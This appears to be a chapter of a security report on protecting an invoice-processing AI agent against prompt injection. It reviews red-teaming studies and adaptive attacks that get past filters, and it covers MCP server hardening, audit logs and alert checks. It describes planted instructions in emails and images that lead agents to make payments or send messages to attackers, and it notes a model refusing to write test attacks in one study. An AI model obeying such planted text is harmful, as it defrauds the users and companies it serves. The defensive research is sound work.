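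Filters that use a model can wrongly flag much more than 0.5% of harmless documents. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect instructions planted in web pages. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14–15% of the harmless pages and Claude Opus 5.5 about 4–5%. The rates may be different for invoices, but at 4% a filter would stop 400 of 10,000 harmless documents.

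### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in a fixed test set were usually written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can change an email after it fails. A low attack success rate therefore shows that the defence resists those particular texts, but it is weak evidence that the defence would resist a revised one.

In January 2025, CAISI tested attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then developed new attacks for that model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used during development.

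Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in October 2026. They started with planted instructions, most of them from real websites, and had a program revise each one after every failure. The original instructions succeeded on a few percent of tasks, and the revised ones on 79% on average. The program could review the agent's whole run, which an outsider sending email normally can't do, so 79% is probably too high for the invoice agent. But an attacker who built a copy of the agent would have much the same information.

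In the largest recent test with official involvement, a competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues analysed the competition with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. They could read the conversation before writing their attack, which most real attackers can't. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

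Adaptive attacks also get past filters that block every attack in fixed tests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adapted attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found attack success rates of up to 50.0% against PIGuard and other defences that had done well on fixed tests, although it used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

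Rules enforced outside the model seem to resist adapted attacks better. In *AutoDojo*, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only one of them, Progent, which restricts tool calls, did the same against adapted attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also tested Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind reached only 2.6%. This result is encouraging but modest evidence because they used one weak model and one attack template. *MetaPI* concludes that no existing defence combines strong security with strong usefulness under adaptive attack.

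A company that uses a model to write its test attacks should check that the model actually writes them. In *MetaPI*, a GPT model achieved only 29% attack success because it often refused to write the planted text. A tester who didn't notice the refusals could mistake the low success rate for evidence of a good defence.

To test a whole deployment, the company should show testers its rules and tool lists and give them a goal to reach by any route, such as "get money into this account". A tester who has read the payment rule probably won't spend long persuading the model, because it would make more sense to look for an old password, get someone to change the supplier's record, or have a real supplier paid twice. The company should turn each successful attack into a permanent test. NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems on November 9, open for comment until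 December 18. Testers can use it to find types of attack they have left out.

### Developer mistakes in MCP Pitfall Lab

Some faults lie in the MCP servers themselves. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, a test framework from April, examined six common developer mistakes:

- A tool's description contains policy, such as an instruction always to send results to a certain address.
- A risky argument, such as a recipient, accepts any text.
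- Data from one tool passes into another that sends or stores it, with no check on the destination.
- Text in an image influences a tool call.
- The server doesn't log the arguments of risky calls.
- The server relies on the agent to restrict itself and doesn't validate risky arguments.

Hao and Tan built email, document and cryptocurrency servers with such mistakes, then made a hardened version of each. The hardened servers check risky arguments, permit only listed destinations and log calls with their arguments. These changes added an average of 27 lines of code per server.

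Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs in the main test. Instructions hidden in images worked best, at 38.7%, which is a good reason for the invoice company to include scanned invoices in its tests. A smaller experiment compared the original and hardened servers:

| Workflow | Attack success, original server | Attack success, hardened server |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
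| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

A code scan found 29 faults in the original servers and none in the hardened ones, yet half the attacks on the hardened cryptocurrency server still succeeded. A clean scan therefore can't replace a test of the running system. Hao and Tan attribute the worse result for documents to changes in the agent's behaviour after hardening, but with only 36 runs per workflow, it could also be chance.

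In another experiment, an image contained the address of an attacker's message channel. With the original server, the agent sent its message to that channel in all five runs. With the hardened server, it sent a message every time but never to the attacker. Five trials without a successful attack are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 45%, so the server's list of permitted destinations is better evidence of safety than the trials.

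The main test used only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Current models would probably follow fewer planted instructions, so 31.9% is a poor estimate for a deployment today. But the servers' faults don't depend on the model. A server that accepts any recipient will accept the attacker's address whenever a model supplies it.

### What the audit record should contain

Each enforcement point should write a record for every call, including the ones it refuses. For the planted payment, the finance server's record could look like this:

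| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | The accounts employee |
| Agent | `invoice-agent` |
| Tool | `create_payment` |
| Arguments | €4,800, account ending 0931, order 2217 |
| Rule version | `payments-12` |
| Decision | Refused: account does not match order |
| Approver | None |
| Result hash | `7c1e…` |
| Trace identifier | `4bf9…` |

A result hash is a fingerprint of the reply to the agent, like the one a gateway keeps of each approved tool. The trace identifier is the same for every call in a task, so an investigator can use it to collect the other records:

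| Time | Recorded by | Call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Gateway | Read email 8841 | Allowed |
| 10:02:16 | Host application | Read order 2217 | Allowed |
| 10:02:21 | Finance server | Pay €4,800 to account ending 0931 | Refused |
| 10:02:27 | Host application | Read the supplier list | Changed: one record returned |
| 10:02:33 | Mail service | Send a message to a stranger | Held |

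The investigator can follow the sequence back to email 8841. If the hash of that result matches the copy in the mailbox, the investigator knows exactly what the agent read. Searching for the same account number may reveal other attempts, and the rule version shows whether an older rule would have let any of them through.

The records show that the email came before the payment attempt, but they can't prove that the email caused it. The investigator can test this by repeating the task several times on the test copy, with and without the email.

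The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes how to carry a trace identifier in the `traceparent` field of a request's `_meta` data. A request ID isn't enough to trace a call, because the client uses a new one when it repeats the call after an approval or a broken connection. A hostile client could also send a false trace identifier, so the gateway should add its own. MCP leaves most logging decisions to developers, as the NSA complained, and its own logging feature is now deprecated. For remote servers, the specification suggests OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces.

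### Sensitive data in the logs

Logging full arguments and results would put bank details, private emails and perhaps access tokens in the log. But if the arguments were left out, the log would show that the agent attempted a payment without showing the destination account, which is what reveals the fraud.

The company should log payment arguments and message recipients in full, since the accounting system and the mail service hold the same data. A hash is usually enough for results and message texts. An ordinary hash of something short, such as an account number, gives little protection, because a thief can hash every possible number until one matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this. Access tokens should never appear in the log.

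A hash can't restore an email that someone has deleted. The company could keep full texts in a separate encrypted store for 30 days, and longer for any task that included a refusal. If nobody discovered a successful attack within that time, the evidence would be lost, but I would still prefer this to keeping every supplier's correspondence indefinitely.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent's tool history is too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so software has to do most of the searching. If that software is a language model, it should have no tools, because the log contains text that attackers wrote.

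### Signs that enforcement has failed

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Calls bypass the gateway | A server receives calls that the gateway never logged |
| A check lets calls through when it breaks | Completed calls have no recorded decision |
| A rule lacks a fact it needs | The log often marks the rule "not applicable" |
| One copy of the gateway has old rules | Two rule versions appear at the same time |
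| Someone reuses an approval | Two payments carry the same approval |
| Approvers don't read the requests | They approve nearly everything within seconds |
| Servers share one credential | The accounting system logs the same caller for everybody |
| The file server has escaped its limits | The laptop records an internet connection from it |
| The rules are too strict | Employees start making the agent's payments by hand |
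| Planted text is steering the agent | After a refusal, the agent tries other tools for the same purpose |

The first sign appears only if somebody compares the two logs. The company can automate this by matching every call in the finance server's log each night to a gateway record with the same trace identifier, tool and arguments. The finance server should send its log to a system that neither the gateway nor the agent can change, because otherwise an intruder could delete the unmatched calls.

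Logging and alerts can fail too, so a day without alerts may mean either that nobody attacked or that the alerts have stopped working. A scheduled script can attempt one forbidden payment to a dummy account every morning. If neither a refusal nor an alert appears within a few minutes, the security team knows something has broken.
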